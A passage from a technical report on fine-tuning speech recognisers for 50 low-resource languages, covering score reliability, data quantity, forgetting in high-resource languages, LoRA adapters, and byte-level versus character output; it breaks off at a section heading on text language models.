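Fine-tuning on an hour or two of speech lowered MMS's average CER from 14.7% to 10.0% on the 26 of the 50 languages for which it already had an adapter and output layer. Even Whisper large-v3 reached 13.8% after fine-tuning, slightly better than the original MMS, which Meta had built for such languages with far more data. But Whisper had an advantage because its fine-tuning data came from the same collections as the test clips, while the original MMS had trained mostly on religious readings.

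### How reliable the scores are

Each language has only 25 test clips, so its individual score is rough, and the averages are more reliable. For 41 of the languages, all the test clips come from a single collection. Some collections consist of Bible readings, which repeat much of their vocabulary. In five languages the test speakers also appear in the training data, because there are no others, and the models' error rates on these five are 54% to 85% of their rates on the rest.

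The test clips also seem easier than average. On the development clips, which include many more speakers with only a few recordings, every model's CER was 5.5 to 8.3 points higher. Zolkepli therefore warns that the test scores overstate the models' accuracy.

The ranking of the models is less certain than the gains. Zolkepli tuned only the learning rate for each model, and a lower rate took MMS from 16.2% to 11.0%. Other models might also rise in the ranking with better settings. The language labels are also less reliable because they come from detection software. Two of the 50 "languages", Teso and Karamojong, come from the same collection, which is itself labeled Turkana.

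### A draft to correct

The model with a CER of 9.5% still had a word error rate (WER) of 35.2%. To reduce word errors, Zolkepli added an external language model, built from each language's training transcripts, to three of the CTC models. This lowered WER by 4.8 to 6.0 points, to 34.4% for MMS, the best result in the study. The gain was smaller than in the Dhivehi experiments, where an external language model cut WER by at least 24 points. Zolkepli's language models were trained on little text, about 30,000 words in the median language, and about a fifth of the words in that language's test set never appeared in it. Adding a language model to the largest Omnilingual model might have brought WER below 34.4%, but Zolkepli did not try this.

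It is unclear whether such a draft saves time. *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency* (2016) found that online workers were slower when they started from a recogniser's output than from scratch, unless the output's WER was below 30%. None of the fine-tuned models averages below 30%. *Evaluating Workflows for Creating Orthographic Transcripts for Oral Corpora* (Gorisch and Schmidt, 2024) found that correcting a draft was no faster than typing from scratch. Both methods took about seven times the length of the recordings, which included interviews, dialect and historic speech.

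An experiment on a language with unsettled spelling had a better result. Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages*, fine-tuned a recogniser on about five hours of Ikema, which has some 1,300 speakers in southern Japan. Two annotators each transcribed half of a recording from scratch and corrected the recogniser's draft of the other half. The drafts had a character error rate (CER) of 25% to 30%, measured against the annotators' own transcripts, but correcting them took one annotator 16% less time than transcribing from scratch, and the other 19% less. Each annotator corrected the half that the other transcribed from scratch, so an easier half can't explain both gains.

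The two Ikema annotators also disagreed on 46% of the words, mostly because of spaces and spelling variants. A 30% WER threshold makes little sense for a language like that, since even a second human transcript would fail it. Most of the fine-tuned models in Zolkepli's study had a lower average CER than the Ikema drafts, so they could plausibly help transcribers too. But the Ikema test had only two participants and less than four minutes of speech.

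### Where the improvement comes from

Some of the gain might come from giving the models the language's name rather than from training. Before fine-tuning, most models had to detect the language from the audio unless it was on their official list, whereas the fine-tuned versions usually received its name. To separate the two effects, Zolkepli gave the models the language's name, or a new language token, without any training. The CER fell from 50.3% to 45.1% for Whisper large-v3 and from 60.9% to 51.5% for Qwen3-ASR 0.6B. Naming the language therefore accounts for about a seventh of Whisper's total gain and a fifth of Qwen's.

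The models also learned quickly to write in the correct script. Before fine-tuning, they used it on between 0% and 78% of the clips in the languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. After one epoch, 13 of the models used it on every clip.

The clearest evidence for transfer comes from models with no pretraining. Zolkepli trained the same architectures from random weights on the same 82 hours, and they ended with CER 60 to 77 points higher than the pretrained versions. After eight epochs, Parakeet still produced repetition loops on 1,145 of the 1,250 test clips. Zolkepli did not tune the learning rate for these runs, so better settings would have helped a little, but 82 hours is far too little speech to train a recogniser from scratch.

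The benefit of pretraining does not seem to come mainly from including the test languages. Twelve of the 50 languages, among them Karbi, Lule Sami, Moroccan Tamazight and Swiss German, are not on the official language list of any model in the study. Before fine-tuning, every model had a CER of at least 46% on these twelve, including the models built for rare languages. Fine-tuning lowered the error rates by 27.9 to 51.0 points, and the best model reached 11.7%. Nearly all the models did slightly worse on these languages than on the other 38, by a median of 2.2 points. The official lists do not fully record the training audio, so some models may have been trained on audio in these languages that was not labeled as such. A few of the twelve are also related to large languages, as Swiss German is to German.

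However, having a related language on Whisper large-v3's list doesn't seem to have mattered much. Among unlisted languages in the Latin script, the model's CER was 14.6% on the 21 with a listed relative and 10.2% on the four without one. Four languages are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the weak effect of relatedness in the experiments with language pairs.

Zolkepli also froze one half of a model at a time to see which half needs training. Qwen3-ASR 0.6B reached 18.2% with everything training, 19.6% with its decoder frozen and 21.0% with its encoder frozen. An encoder that had never trained on these languages therefore already gave the decoder most of the information it needed. The same was true for Whisper small but not for models with simpler decoders. With its encoder frozen, Parakeet improved only from 55.7% to 53.5%. A new CTC output layer on a frozen w2v-BERT encoder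 had a CER of 77.6%, compared with 12.7% when the encoder trained too. A CTC layer can only read off a character from each frame, so the encoder has to adapt.

### One language at a time

Zolkepli fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-ASR 0.6B for each language, and the average CER was 2.8 points lower than for a shared model trained on the same clips from all 50 languages. Only eight languages did better in the shared model. Even the seven languages with fewer than 500 training clips, which might have been expected to benefit from the other languages' data, did better on their own.

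One possible reason is that a small model must divide its limited capacity among 50 languages. *WaxalNet*'s joint model for 19 languages had a similar but smaller disadvantage of about one point of WER.

Training only the small built-in adapters in MMS gave the opposite result. Separate adapters for each language reached an average CER of 16.8%, while one set shared by all 50 languages reached 14.0%. This may be because learning what the languages have in common, such as the types of recording, takes a lot of data when so few weights can change.

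Training on many low-resource languages also gave little advantage in learning new ones. Zolkepli trained four models on 40 of the languages, then fine-tuned both these and the original versions on the remaining ten. Before any training on the ten, the Whisper small model trained on 40 languages was 11 points ahead of the original. After fine-tuning on 25 clips of each new language, the lead was gone, and in most of the runs the model trained on 40 languages was slightly behind.

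### Recordings from another collection

Since the training and test clips come from the same collections, a model could have learned a collection's recording conditions and spelling as well as the language. Zolkepli checked this with FLEURS, but could use only Finnish, Gujarati, Lingala and Shona, because the study's clips for the other shared languages included FLEURS recordings.

On these four languages, the 16 models that had gained at least five points on the study's own clips kept a median of 79% of that gain on FLEURS, and the lowest kept 33%. The fine-tuned models also ranked in nearly the same order on both test sets. Most of the improvement was therefore in handling the language itself, at least for these four.

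Four models did worse on FLEURS after fine-tuning: MMS, one of the Omnilingual models and two versions of Gemma 4. All four had already transcribed these languages well, with a CER of 11.0% or less on the study's clips. Meta had trained MMS and Omnilingual on FLEURS, so part of their decline may be the loss of that advantage. Fine-tuning on a small mixed dataset can evidently worsen a model's performance on a low-resource language it already handles.

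Other results from Africa show how much the benefit of fine-tuning depends on the starting point. In *WaxalNet*, fine-tuning lowered the best WER for Wolaytta by 48.5 points. For Lingala, the best fine-tuned model had a WER of 30.1%, slightly worse than the 29.5% MMS achieved without fine-tuning.

Narrow training data can also make a model worse on other kinds of speech. In a separate experiment on Malay, Zolkepli fine-tuned models on 60 hours of call-centre recordings and tested them on 12 types of recording, from parliamentary speeches to singing. Whisper large-v3's CER fell from 8.9% to 6.0%. Between the second and tenth epochs, the smallest Whisper model improved on the call-centre recordings, but its CER on the broader test rose from 28.4% to 36.6%.

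The Malay experiment also shows how easily a weak baseline can exaggerate the gain from fine-tuning. With the language set to Malay, large-v3 had a CER of 14.9% before fine-tuning, mainly because it translated the English that speakers mixed in. With automatic language detection, its CER was 8.9%. Fine-tuning lowered CER by 2.9 points from the better baseline, but the gain would have been 8.9 points if measured from the worse one.

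### How much speech it takes

Zolkepli repeated the fine-tuning with limits of between 25 and 4,000 clips per language, using every available clip for languages that had fewer than the limit. The table shows the resulting CERs in percent.

| Clips per language | Total hours | Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | Whisper small | Whisper large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 54.6 |
| 25 | 2 | 39.3 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
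| 100 | 8 | 28.4 | 26.7 | 22.4 |
| 500 | 42 | 20.4 | 18.7 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 14.3 |
| 2,000 | 159 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| 4,000 | 279 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 12.8 |

The first 25 clips, or roughly two and a half minutes of speech per language, produced about half of the total improvement. Between 25 and 500 clips, the data grew 19-fold and the error rates roughly halved. This is close to Whisper's original results, where WER halved for every 16-fold increase in training hours. Whisper's figure came from comparing different languages, while this comparison keeps the languages the same and changes only the amount of speech, so it is much better evidence that more speech lowers the errors.

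New recordings helped more than extra training on the same ones. Training on 1,000 clips for three epochs processes about as much audio as training on 100 clips for 24, but the larger set lowered CER by a further 9.7 points for Qwen3-ASR 0.6B and 9.1 for Whisper small. Most models with a full decoder came within a point of their best result by the third epoch. By the twentieth, Whisper small had almost memorised its training set without improving on the test. The CTC models and transducers continued to improve for ten epochs or more.

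For 11 of the languages, Zolkepli added public recordings from Common Voice to the study's own training clips, which lowered the CER of Qwen3-ASR 0.6B by another 4.1 points. Training on Common Voice alone gave worse results than training on the study's own clips, even though Common Voice had three times as many. This is partly because the test clips come from the same collections as the study's own training data.

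### Why some languages stayed hard

The lowest CER any model reached was about 1% for Haitian Creole and 2% for Khasi and Southern Pastaza Quechua. It was 37% for Tibetan, 30% for Nigerian Fulfulde and 25% for Breton. Nigerian Fulfulde was also one of the languages that improved little with fine-tuning in Meta's own experiments with Omnilingual ASR.

The number of training clips did not predict which languages would be hard (the rank correlation was −0.09). The main experiment capped every language at 1,000 clips and most reached the cap, so this doesn't contradict the benefit of more data. The type of recording mattered more. CER was 7.4 points higher in the half of the languages with shorter clips than in the other half, and 6.7 points higher in the half with more speakers.

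When a language has only a few voices, the test clips tend to sound like the training clips, which makes the test easier, so good scores on those languages don't mean developers should record fewer speakers. Together, the properties that Zolkepli measured left 64% of the differences between languages unexplained. Errors in the transcripts could account for some of the rest, since all the models tend to fail on the same languages.

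### What the high-resource languages lost

Zolkepli tested 20 models on English, Spanish, French and German sentences from FLEURS before and after fine-tuning. All 20 got worse, with a median rise in CER of 5.7 points. CER for Nemotron 3.5 streaming, a small transducer, rose from 5.1% to 51.4%. The much larger Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe 30B had the smallest rise, 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

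An earlier run of the 30B model even improved on the four languages, from 3.7% to 1.8%. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. In this run Zolkepli froze the experts and some other parts, and trained only 6% of the weights. The model's CER on the 50 low-resource languages was about 16.0%, almost the same as the 15.8% it reached when nearly all the weights were trained. This single run is the only case in the study where both groups of languages gained, and Zolkepli does not explain it.

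Fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse at a language that was in its training data. Finnish is the only one of the 50 languages on Qwen3-ASR's official list. After the 1.7-billion-weight version was fine-tuned on data that included up to 1,000 Finnish clips, its CER on Finnish rose from 8.6% to 15.1%. These numbers are rough because they come from only 25 test clips, but the smaller version also got worse at Finnish.

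More replay would probably have prevented much of the loss in English and the other three languages. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes a recogniser for 28 languages in which a small trainable network connects a speech encoder to a language model. Fine-tuning it on Ukrainian alone raised its Spanish WER from 4.1% to 90.3%. Mixing in 1,000 recordings from each of the original languages returned those languages to nearly their original accuracy, and Ukrainian was only 1.2 points worse than without the added recordings.

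The damage to English can also affect speakers of low-resource languages, many of whom mix English words into their speech. Zolkepli tested this on synthetic recordings of five languages mixed with English. Most models transcribed the mixed sentences better after fine-tuning, because they had improved so much in the main language. But in Gujarati, Burmese and Tajik, the share of English words that the median model wrote in English fell from 12% to 1%. The models left out the rest or wrote them in the other language's script.

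### Adapters

Zolkepli also fine-tuned three models with LoRA adapters, which had 3.6% as many weights as the whole model. For the low-resource languages, the CER was slightly higher than with full fine-tuning: 14.6% instead of 13.5% for Whisper large-v3, 18.4% instead of 18.2% for Qwen3-ASR 0.6B, and 11.7% instead of 11.0% for MMS.

LoRA reduced forgetting in two of the three models compared with full fine-tuning. On the four high-resource languages, Qwen lost 4.3 points with LoRA instead of 9.4, and MMS lost 1.8 instead of 2.5. Whisper large-v3 lost more with LoRA, 4.3 points compared with 3.4.

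That seems to conflict with Holyoak's experiment, in which an adapter on Whisper-medium left English, French, German and Spanish almost unchanged. But Holyoak's adapter was only in the decoder, and its training data included some English. Zolkepli's was in both the encoder and decoder, and was trained without replay at 30 times Holyoak's learning rate. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

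The adapter's position seems to matter. Xiao, Mahmudi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned Whisper small on Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu with only 3.6 hours of recordings. English WER rose from 15.7% to 18.3% with LoRA in the decoder only, to 26.2% with full fine-tuning, and to 31.3% with LoRA in the encoder only. However, decoder-only LoRA improved Lelepa recognition the least, with a CER of 34.7%, compared with 28.4% for LoRA in both the encoder and decoder.

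The same study found that a model trained with LoRA can forget more than a fully fine-tuned one when it learns two new languages in turn. Training on Lelepa after Nafsan raised the LoRA model's WER on Nafsan from 53.2% to 84.4%, while the fully fine-tuned model's WER stayed at about 46%. But the fully fine-tuned model had barely learned Lelepa, with a WER of 83.7%, so the comparison somewhat favors full fine-tuning.

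In *Adapting Where It Matters*, Xiao, Holden and Dang (2026) fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 on ten hours of Kinyarwanda. Full fine-tuning raised its WER on English from 11.1% to 105.5%. LoRA adapters raised it only to 12.9%, and the WER on Kinyarwanda was just 1.4 points higher than with full fine-tuning. Whisper large-v3 lost far less accuracy when Zolkepli fully fine-tuned it, possibly because training on 50 languages at once makes a model less likely to treat all speech as one language.

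Research on machine translation suggests that the fine-tuning method matters less than the amount of training. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (Liu and Niehues, 2025) found no clear advantage for LoRA over full fine-tuning. Models forgot more when they were smaller or were fine-tuned on more data. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, translation quality in the other languages hardly changed, but with 1.2 million it became much worse.

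### How much of the narrowing is damage

When the low-resource error rate L falls and the high-resource error rate H rises, both changes narrow the gap, and the share of the narrowing that comes from damage to the high-resource languages is

$$s = \frac{\Delta H}{\Delta H - \Delta L}$$

For Whisper large-v3, L fell by 36.8 points of CER and H rose by 3.4, so the gap shrank by 40.2 points and the share from damage is 3.4/40.2, or about 8%. For Qwen3-ASR 0.6B, L fell by 42.7 points and H rose by 9.4, so the share is 9.4/52.1, or about 18%. The table also gives these changes for the other versions of these models, MMS and the transducer that collapsed.

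| Model | Weights trained | Fall in L | Rise in H | Narrowing of the gap | Share from damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | All | 36.8 | 3.4 | 40.2 | 8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | LoRA | 35.7 | 4.3 | 40.0 | 11% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | All | 42.7 | 9.4 | 52.1 | 18% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | LoRA | 42.5 | 4.3 | 46.8 | 9% |
| MMS | All | 19.6 | 2.5 | 22.1 | 11% |
| MMS | LoRA | 18.9 | 1.8 | 20.7 | 9% |
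| MMS | Its own small adapters, one shared set | 16.6 | 0.6 | 17.2 | 3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 streaming | All | 32.8 | 46.4 | 79.2 | 59% |

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap more for Nemotron 3.5 streaming than for any other model in the table, but the model still ended up with the highest error rates in both groups. Its gap reversed, since it now makes more errors in English, Spanish, French and German than in the 50 low-resource languages.

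Full fine-tuning narrowed Qwen3-ASR 0.6B's gap between high-resource and low-resource languages by about five points more than LoRA did, but almost all of the difference came from errors in the high-resource languages that LoRA avoided. The low-resource languages gained only 0.2 points more than they did with LoRA, which is within the margin of error.

These shares are approximate because L and H come from different test sets. Zolkepli measured L on clips from the same collections as the training data and H on FLEURS. The training data included part of FLEURS, but not in these four languages. The gain in L would probably be smaller on unfamiliar recordings. If every model kept only the median 79% of its gain, the share from damage would rise from 8% to about 10% for the fully fine-tuned Whisper and from 18% to about 22% for Qwen. The four high-resource languages are all European, and the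 study did not test what happened to others such as Chinese or Arabic.

The study's results for 36 Latin-script languages do allow a comparison on one test set. Whisper large-v3 officially supports 11 of these languages. Before fine-tuning, its average CER was 18.1% on those 11 and about 56% on the other 25. Afterwards it was 8.5% and about 14%, so the gap shrank from 38 points to about five. The supported languages were all in the training data this time.

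## Speech recognisers that write bytes

Zolkepli could fine-tune Whisper on 50 languages in 11 writing systems without adding characters to its vocabulary, because Whisper builds its tokens from bytes. A recogniser can also output the bytes themselves, with no learned vocabulary. Both approaches remove one disadvantage of languages with rare scripts, but they make the output longer, and researchers have tested them almost entirely on large languages.

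### How UTF-8 spells a letter

Unicode, the standard for digital text, gives every character a number called a code point. UTF-8 encodes each code point as one to four bytes (*Back to Bytes*, 2025). The table shows three examples, with each byte written as eight bits and as two hexadecimal digits.

| Character | Code point | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | U+0061 | 01100001 | 61 |
| é | U+00E9 | 11000011 10101001 | C3 A9 |
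| က (Burmese) | U+1000 | 11100001 10000000 10000000 | E1 80 80 |

In UTF-8, a byte that starts with 0 is a complete character. In a longer character, the first byte starts with as many ones as the character has bytes, and every later byte starts with 10. The remaining bits hold the code point. The code point of က is 0001000000000000 in 16 bits. UTF-8 puts the first four bits after 1110 in the first byte, and the other twelve after 10 in the next two bytes, six in each.

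An output layer with 256 options, one for each byte value, can spell every language in Unicode, but the output is longer in scripts whose characters take more than one byte. The Burmese word ကား ("car") has three characters and takes nine bytes, while the English word takes three. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) counts about 131 bytes in an average English sentence and 257 in a Russian one, because Cyrillic letters take two bytes each.

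Many byte sequences are also invalid. The byte 80 cannot start a character, and E1 needs two more bytes after it. Only about 28% of the 65,536 possible byte pairs are valid text. If a recogniser outputs E1 80 and then "a", the Burmese letter is incomplete and the software has to drop or replace it. If it gets only the last byte wrong, the result may be a valid but different letter. For example, E1 80 81 is ခ, the next letter of the Burmese alphabet.

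Models have to learn the rules of valid UTF-8 from examples. Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, trained a text model with byte-based tokens on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its general ability to predict text levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens, but it needed 4.2 billion to produce valid UTF-8 reliably, and it did worse on rare characters. A recogniser trained on only a few hours of speech in a rare script could well have the same problem.

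### Pure bytes, merged bytes and learned codes

A pure-byte recogniser chooses one of the 256 byte values at each step. Whisper and many others merge frequent byte sequences into longer tokens and keep single bytes for everything else. A learned code also represents each character as a few numbers from 0 to 255, but those numbers are learned in training, so the code can suit speech better than UTF-8.

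Merging bytes into longer tokens mainly helps the languages that supplied the text for the vocabulary. According to *BuzzASR*, a Whisper token covers 4.83 characters on average in English and 0.37 in Lao. At those rates, a text of 130 characters takes about 27 tokens in English and 351 in Lao. A Lao letter has three bytes, so the Lao text would take at most 390 tokens if each byte were a token. Whisper is therefore already close to a pure-byte recogniser in Lao.

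### Bytes against characters

In *Bytes Are All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2018) ran the first full test of byte output in speech recognition. They trained encoder-decoder models on about 76,000 hours of transcribed voice searches and dictation in four languages. For each language, they compared a model that outputs characters with an otherwise identical one that outputs bytes. The table shows word error rates, except for Japanese, where they counted errors in smaller units to avoid dividing the text into words.

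| Language | Training hours | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27,500 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Spanish | 16,300 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Japanese | 16,500 | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| Korean | 16,100 | 26.5% | 25.8% |

In English and Spanish, nearly every letter is a single byte, so predicting bytes is almost the same task as predicting characters. In Japanese and Korean, the model did slightly better with bytes, even though it had to get several of them right for each character.

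Deng, Hsiao and Ghoshal (2022) at Apple got the opposite result in Mandarin. In *Bilingual End-to-End ASR with Byte-Level Subwords*, they trained on 1,000 hours of dictation and found a character error rate (CER) of 14.6% with characters and 17.8% with bytes. In a bilingual version, the average Mandarin transcript took 25.7 output steps in bytes, compared with 9.7 in characters.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the character models of Li and colleagues lacked some of the characters in the test. Their Japanese model had a vocabulary of about 4,800 characters and lacked 2.1% of the test characters, while their Korean model lacked 1.0%. Their byte models could spell all of them. Deng and colleagues gave their character model every character it would need, so their byte model didn't have this advantage. They also had far less data to learn valid byte sequences from, and their byte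 model had 48 million weights, compared with 78 million for the character model.

Model size also complicates a later Google comparison. *UML* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 large languages and found an average word error rate of 12.6% with bytes and 11.3% with a vocabulary of 8,000 word pieces. Bytes did worse in every language except Chinese, where the two tied. The difference was 2.5 points in Hindi and 2.9 in Japanese. But the byte model's decoder had only 3.1 million weights, compared with 18.1 million for the word-piece model, because a smaller vocabulary needs a smaller output layer. Some of the 15 million weights saved could have been used elsewhere in the decoder.

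### Adding languages to a byte model

A byte model can learn a new script without new outputs, which a character model would need. Li and colleagues used this property to build a multilingual recogniser in stages. They trained it on English and Japanese, then added Spanish and later Korean. Each time, they gave the new language the largest share of the training data and kept the older ones in to limit forgetting.

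| Model | English | Japanese | Spanish | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate byte models | 6.9% | 13.2% | 11.2% | 25.8% |
| Characters, English and Japanese | 9.5% | 13.9% | | |
| Bytes, English and Japanese | 8.9% | 13.3% | | |
| Bytes, Spanish added | 8.6% | 13.2% | 11.0% | |
| Bytes, Korean added | 8.4% | 13.4% | 11.3% | 26.0% |
| Larger byte model, given the language | 6.6% | 12.6% | 10.7% | 24.7% |

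English improved as the model learned Spanish and Korean, but its error rate of 8.4% was still worse than the English-only model's. The model in the last row removed that loss. It had six decoder layers instead of two, and it also received a label for the language and, in a final stage, extra English. On average it made 4.4% fewer errors than the separate models. The study has no character model of the same size with the same label, so it doesn't show how much of this gain came from bytes. Staged training mattered, since a similar model trained on all four languages from the start had an error rate of 8.6% in English.

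Bytes seemed to help more when speakers mixed languages. Li and colleagues selected 476 Japanese test recordings that contained English, usually a single word such as "Google". For models trained only on Japanese, the error rate was 36.5% with characters and 22.4% with bytes, a relative reduction of 38.6%. This figure comes from comparing the two Japanese-only models, although the paper's abstract attributes it to the multilingual byte model. When both kinds of model were also trained on English, the error rates were 21.4% with characters and 20.5% with bytes. A character model trained on both languages therefore got most of the benefit.

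### Better ways to merge

Merging shortens the output, but a merged token can end in the middle of a character. In Deng and colleagues' Mandarin experiments, merging lowered the CER from 17.8% to 15.7%, still above the character model's 14.6%. Most of the remaining difference came from deletions where the model had produced invalid bytes. A repair program recovered as many valid characters as it could, but they were often the wrong ones.

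They reduced the problem by changing how the merging algorithm counts. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so they discouraged tokens longer than that. If a candidate token of *l* bytes occurs *c* times in the training text, its adjusted count is

$$c' = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } l \le 3 \\ (1-\alpha)\,c & \text{if } l > 3 \end{cases}$$

With α at 0.99, a four-byte sequence that occurs 10,000 times counts as if it occurred 100 times. The algorithm then uses more of its vocabulary for whole characters. This change and a similar penalty on English words in the Mandarin text lowered the CER to 14.5%, level with the character model.

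The bilingual version had a character error rate of 14.3% in Mandarin and a word error rate of 11.5% in English. The baseline, which used characters for Mandarin and word pieces for English, had 14.6% and 12.1%. With 5,000 hours per language, the bilingual version had 9.9% in Mandarin and 7.0% in English, against 10.2% and 7.2% for the baseline, so its advantage shrank in English but stayed at 0.3 points in Mandarin. Separate models for each language did better, at 9.3% and 6.4%.

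Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled recent comparison of byte-based outputs in *BBPE16*. They trained the same recogniser to output merged characters, merged UTF-8 bytes or merged UTF-16 bytes. UTF-16 is another Unicode encoding, which uses two bytes for most characters, including က. All three versions had nearly the same error rates in English and Korean. On the cleaner Korean test, for example, the rates were 18.5%, 18.7% and 18.6% respectively. UTF-16 shortened Chinese output by up to 10.4% compared with UTF-8.

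Their vocabularies also show that a shortage of space can be a problem for common scripts as well as rare ones. A 7,000-token vocabulary for English, Korean and Chinese, built by merging characters, had so little room for English that an average English recording took 76.5 tokens. Merging UTF-8 bytes instead reduced this to 45.4, because the vocabulary no longer needed a separate entry for every Korean and Chinese character.

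### Codes learned from speech

UTF-8 assigns bytes without regard to sound, so two characters pronounced the same can have quite different bytes. Hsiao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Byte-Level Representation for End-to-End ASR*, trained a network to design a better code for English and Mandarin. It represents each character as a list of numbers and approximates that list in three steps. The first step picks the closest of 256 stored lists, the second picks the closest match to the remainder, and the third does the same for what still remains. The three choices, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, are the character's bytes.

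To turn bytes back into text, the system adds up the stored lists, *e*, and picks the most probable character *w*:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} P\big(w \mid e_1(b_1) + e_2(b_2) + e_3(b_3)\big)$$

Even a wrong or incomplete set of bytes then produces some character, possibly the right one. Training uses audio as well as text, so the code can reflect how characters sound.

The recognisers were trained on 10,000 hours of English and 14,000 of Mandarin. Both byte systems merged frequent byte sequences, and the table shows their results with a vocabulary of about 8,000, the same size as the character system's.

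| Output | English WER | Mandarin CER |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 9.61% | 9.77% |
| Merged UTF-8 bytes | 8.70% | 9.92% |
| Merged learned bytes | 8.19% | 9.55% |

The recogniser made 5.8% fewer errors in English and 3.7% fewer in Mandarin with the learned code than with UTF-8. Much of the gain depended on letting the audio influence the code; without that, the error rates were 8.61% in English and 9.71% in Mandarin. With two bytes per character, the Mandarin character error rate rose to 10.70%. The 65,536 possible combinations should have been enough, but the network left many of them unused.

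The learned code lacks the main advantage of bytes for low-resource languages, which is that UTF-8 can already encode every character in Unicode. A code trained on English and Chinese cannot represent the Burmese letter က, and adding Burmese would mean training the code again with Burmese speech and text.

### Almost no low-resource languages

The four Google and Apple studies together cover twelve languages, including English and Hindi, but no low-resource ones. The smallest training set for any language was 1,000 hours, a hundred times the ten-hour threshold that many speech researchers use to define low-resource. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a pure-byte recogniser on low-resource languages, and Kim and colleagues used only English, Korean and Chinese. In speech synthesis, where the model reads bytes instead of writing them, *Multilingual Byte2Speech Models for Scalable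 Low-resource Speech Synthesis* (2021) found that bytes produced more intelligible speech than phonemes even in Telugu, for which it had much less data. That result may not carry over to recognition, because pronouncing a given spelling is a different task from producing one.

The closest evidence comes from *BuzzASR*, which compared two ways of fine-tuning Whisper large-v3 on one language at a time. One kept Whisper's vocabulary, while the other replaced it with merged bytes learned from text in that language and also trained the decoder on this text. Each language had about ten hours of FLEURS recordings, and some also had Common Voice recordings.

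| Language | Characters per token, Whisper's vocabulary | Characters per token, new vocabulary | CER, untouched | CER, fine-tuned with Whisper's vocabulary | CER, fine-tuned with new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lao | 0.37 | 5.04 | 61.1% | 81.6% | 21.0% |
| Burmese | 0.37 | 2.54 | 123.3% | 84.4% | 24.0% |
| Georgian | 0.41 | 4.58 | 19.4% | 72.7% | 12.5% |
| Amharic | 0.43 | 3.52 | 191.4% | 49.4% | 9.1% |
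| Swahili | 2.56 | 5.96 | 22.9% | 17.9% | 12.7% |
| English | 4.83 | 5.81 | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.4% |

The new vocabulary helped most where Whisper's own tokens are shortest. The extra text does not explain this, since a Lao model that was trained on text but kept Whisper's vocabulary still had a CER of 81.2%.

The size of the effect is suspicious, though. Fine-tuning with Whisper's vocabulary made Georgian and Lao much worse than no fine-tuning. Part of the cause may be a decoding setting that prevented loops by not letting a model repeat any run of three tokens. In English that rules out repeating a phrase of several words, but in Lao three tokens are about one character, so the model could hardly use the same letter twice. The setting can't be the whole explanation, because the paper reports the same setting for the model without fine-tuning, which did far better in Georgian. Fine-tuning was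 also unstable in general. Tamil's error rate rose from 12.3% to 67.6% with Whisper's vocabulary and to 78.6% with the new one.

Zolkepli's results suggest a smaller penalty. In that work, Whisper large-v3 kept its own tokens and had no such ban on repetition. After fine-tuning, its CER in Burmese, Tibetan and Lao was 7.3 to 15.6 points higher than the median of three CTC models. The CTC models write whole characters, but they also learned from more languages before fine-tuning, so the difference is not all due to Whisper writing bytes.

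### When the output runs out of room

Part of that difference came from the limit on the decoder's output, which is needed because a decoder stuck in a loop could otherwise run forever. Zolkepli set the limit at 40 tokens plus 30 for each second of audio, which allows 340 tokens for a ten-second clip. At the rates in *BuzzASR*, that is room for about 1,640 characters of English, far more than anyone can say in ten seconds, but only about 126 characters of Lao. The correct transcript was over the limit for 12 of the 25 Lao test clips and 17 of the 25 Tibetan ones, so even a perfect model would have stopped before the end of those clips.

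Doubling the allowance per second narrowed Whisper's deficit in these languages by at most 4.0 points, so the limit explains some of the shortfall but not most of it. Averaged over all 50 languages, the change was at most 0.3 points for any of the seven models tested, too small to reveal the problem.

A higher limit doesn't make the output faster. *BuzzASR* reports that Whisper large-v3 produced about 73 tokens per second on a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, a 130-character text would take about 0.4 seconds in English and 4.8 in Lao. With the new Lao vocabulary, the Lao text would take about as long as the English one, but that vocabulary suits only Lao.

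### What bytes can and cannot fix

Byte output does solve the problem of missing characters, and adding characters to a model instead can disrupt it. When Zolkepli first added characters to the two transducers, both models were disrupted before any training had taken place. Parakeet output the first of its added characters repeatedly on 221 of 1,250 test clips, and Nemotron 3.5 streaming did the same on 1,149. Initialising the new weights differently prevented this but made Nemotron learn more slowly. After fine-tuning, the transducers had an average CER of 24.6% in the Latin script and 38.2% in other scripts, while models that could already write every character did about equally well in both.

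However, models that need new characters can still perform well. The CTC models in the same study also needed new characters or a completely new output layer, and they had the lowest error rates. For a team that adds one language to a CTC model, a list of that language's letters is simpler than bytes and keeps the output short.

Changing the kind of output also cannot make up for speech that was never in the training data. Whisper large-v3 could produce the characters of all 50 languages, but it got about half the characters wrong until Zolkepli fine-tuned it on speech in those languages.

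## Text language models: the accuracy gap and continued training

Large language models also do better in some languages than in others. In the strongest models of 2026, the gap on common tests of knowledge has shrunk to a few percentage points. Smaller models that anyone can download lag much further behind in low-resource languages, and researchers have mostly used these smaller models to test whether further training helps.

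### The gap in 2026

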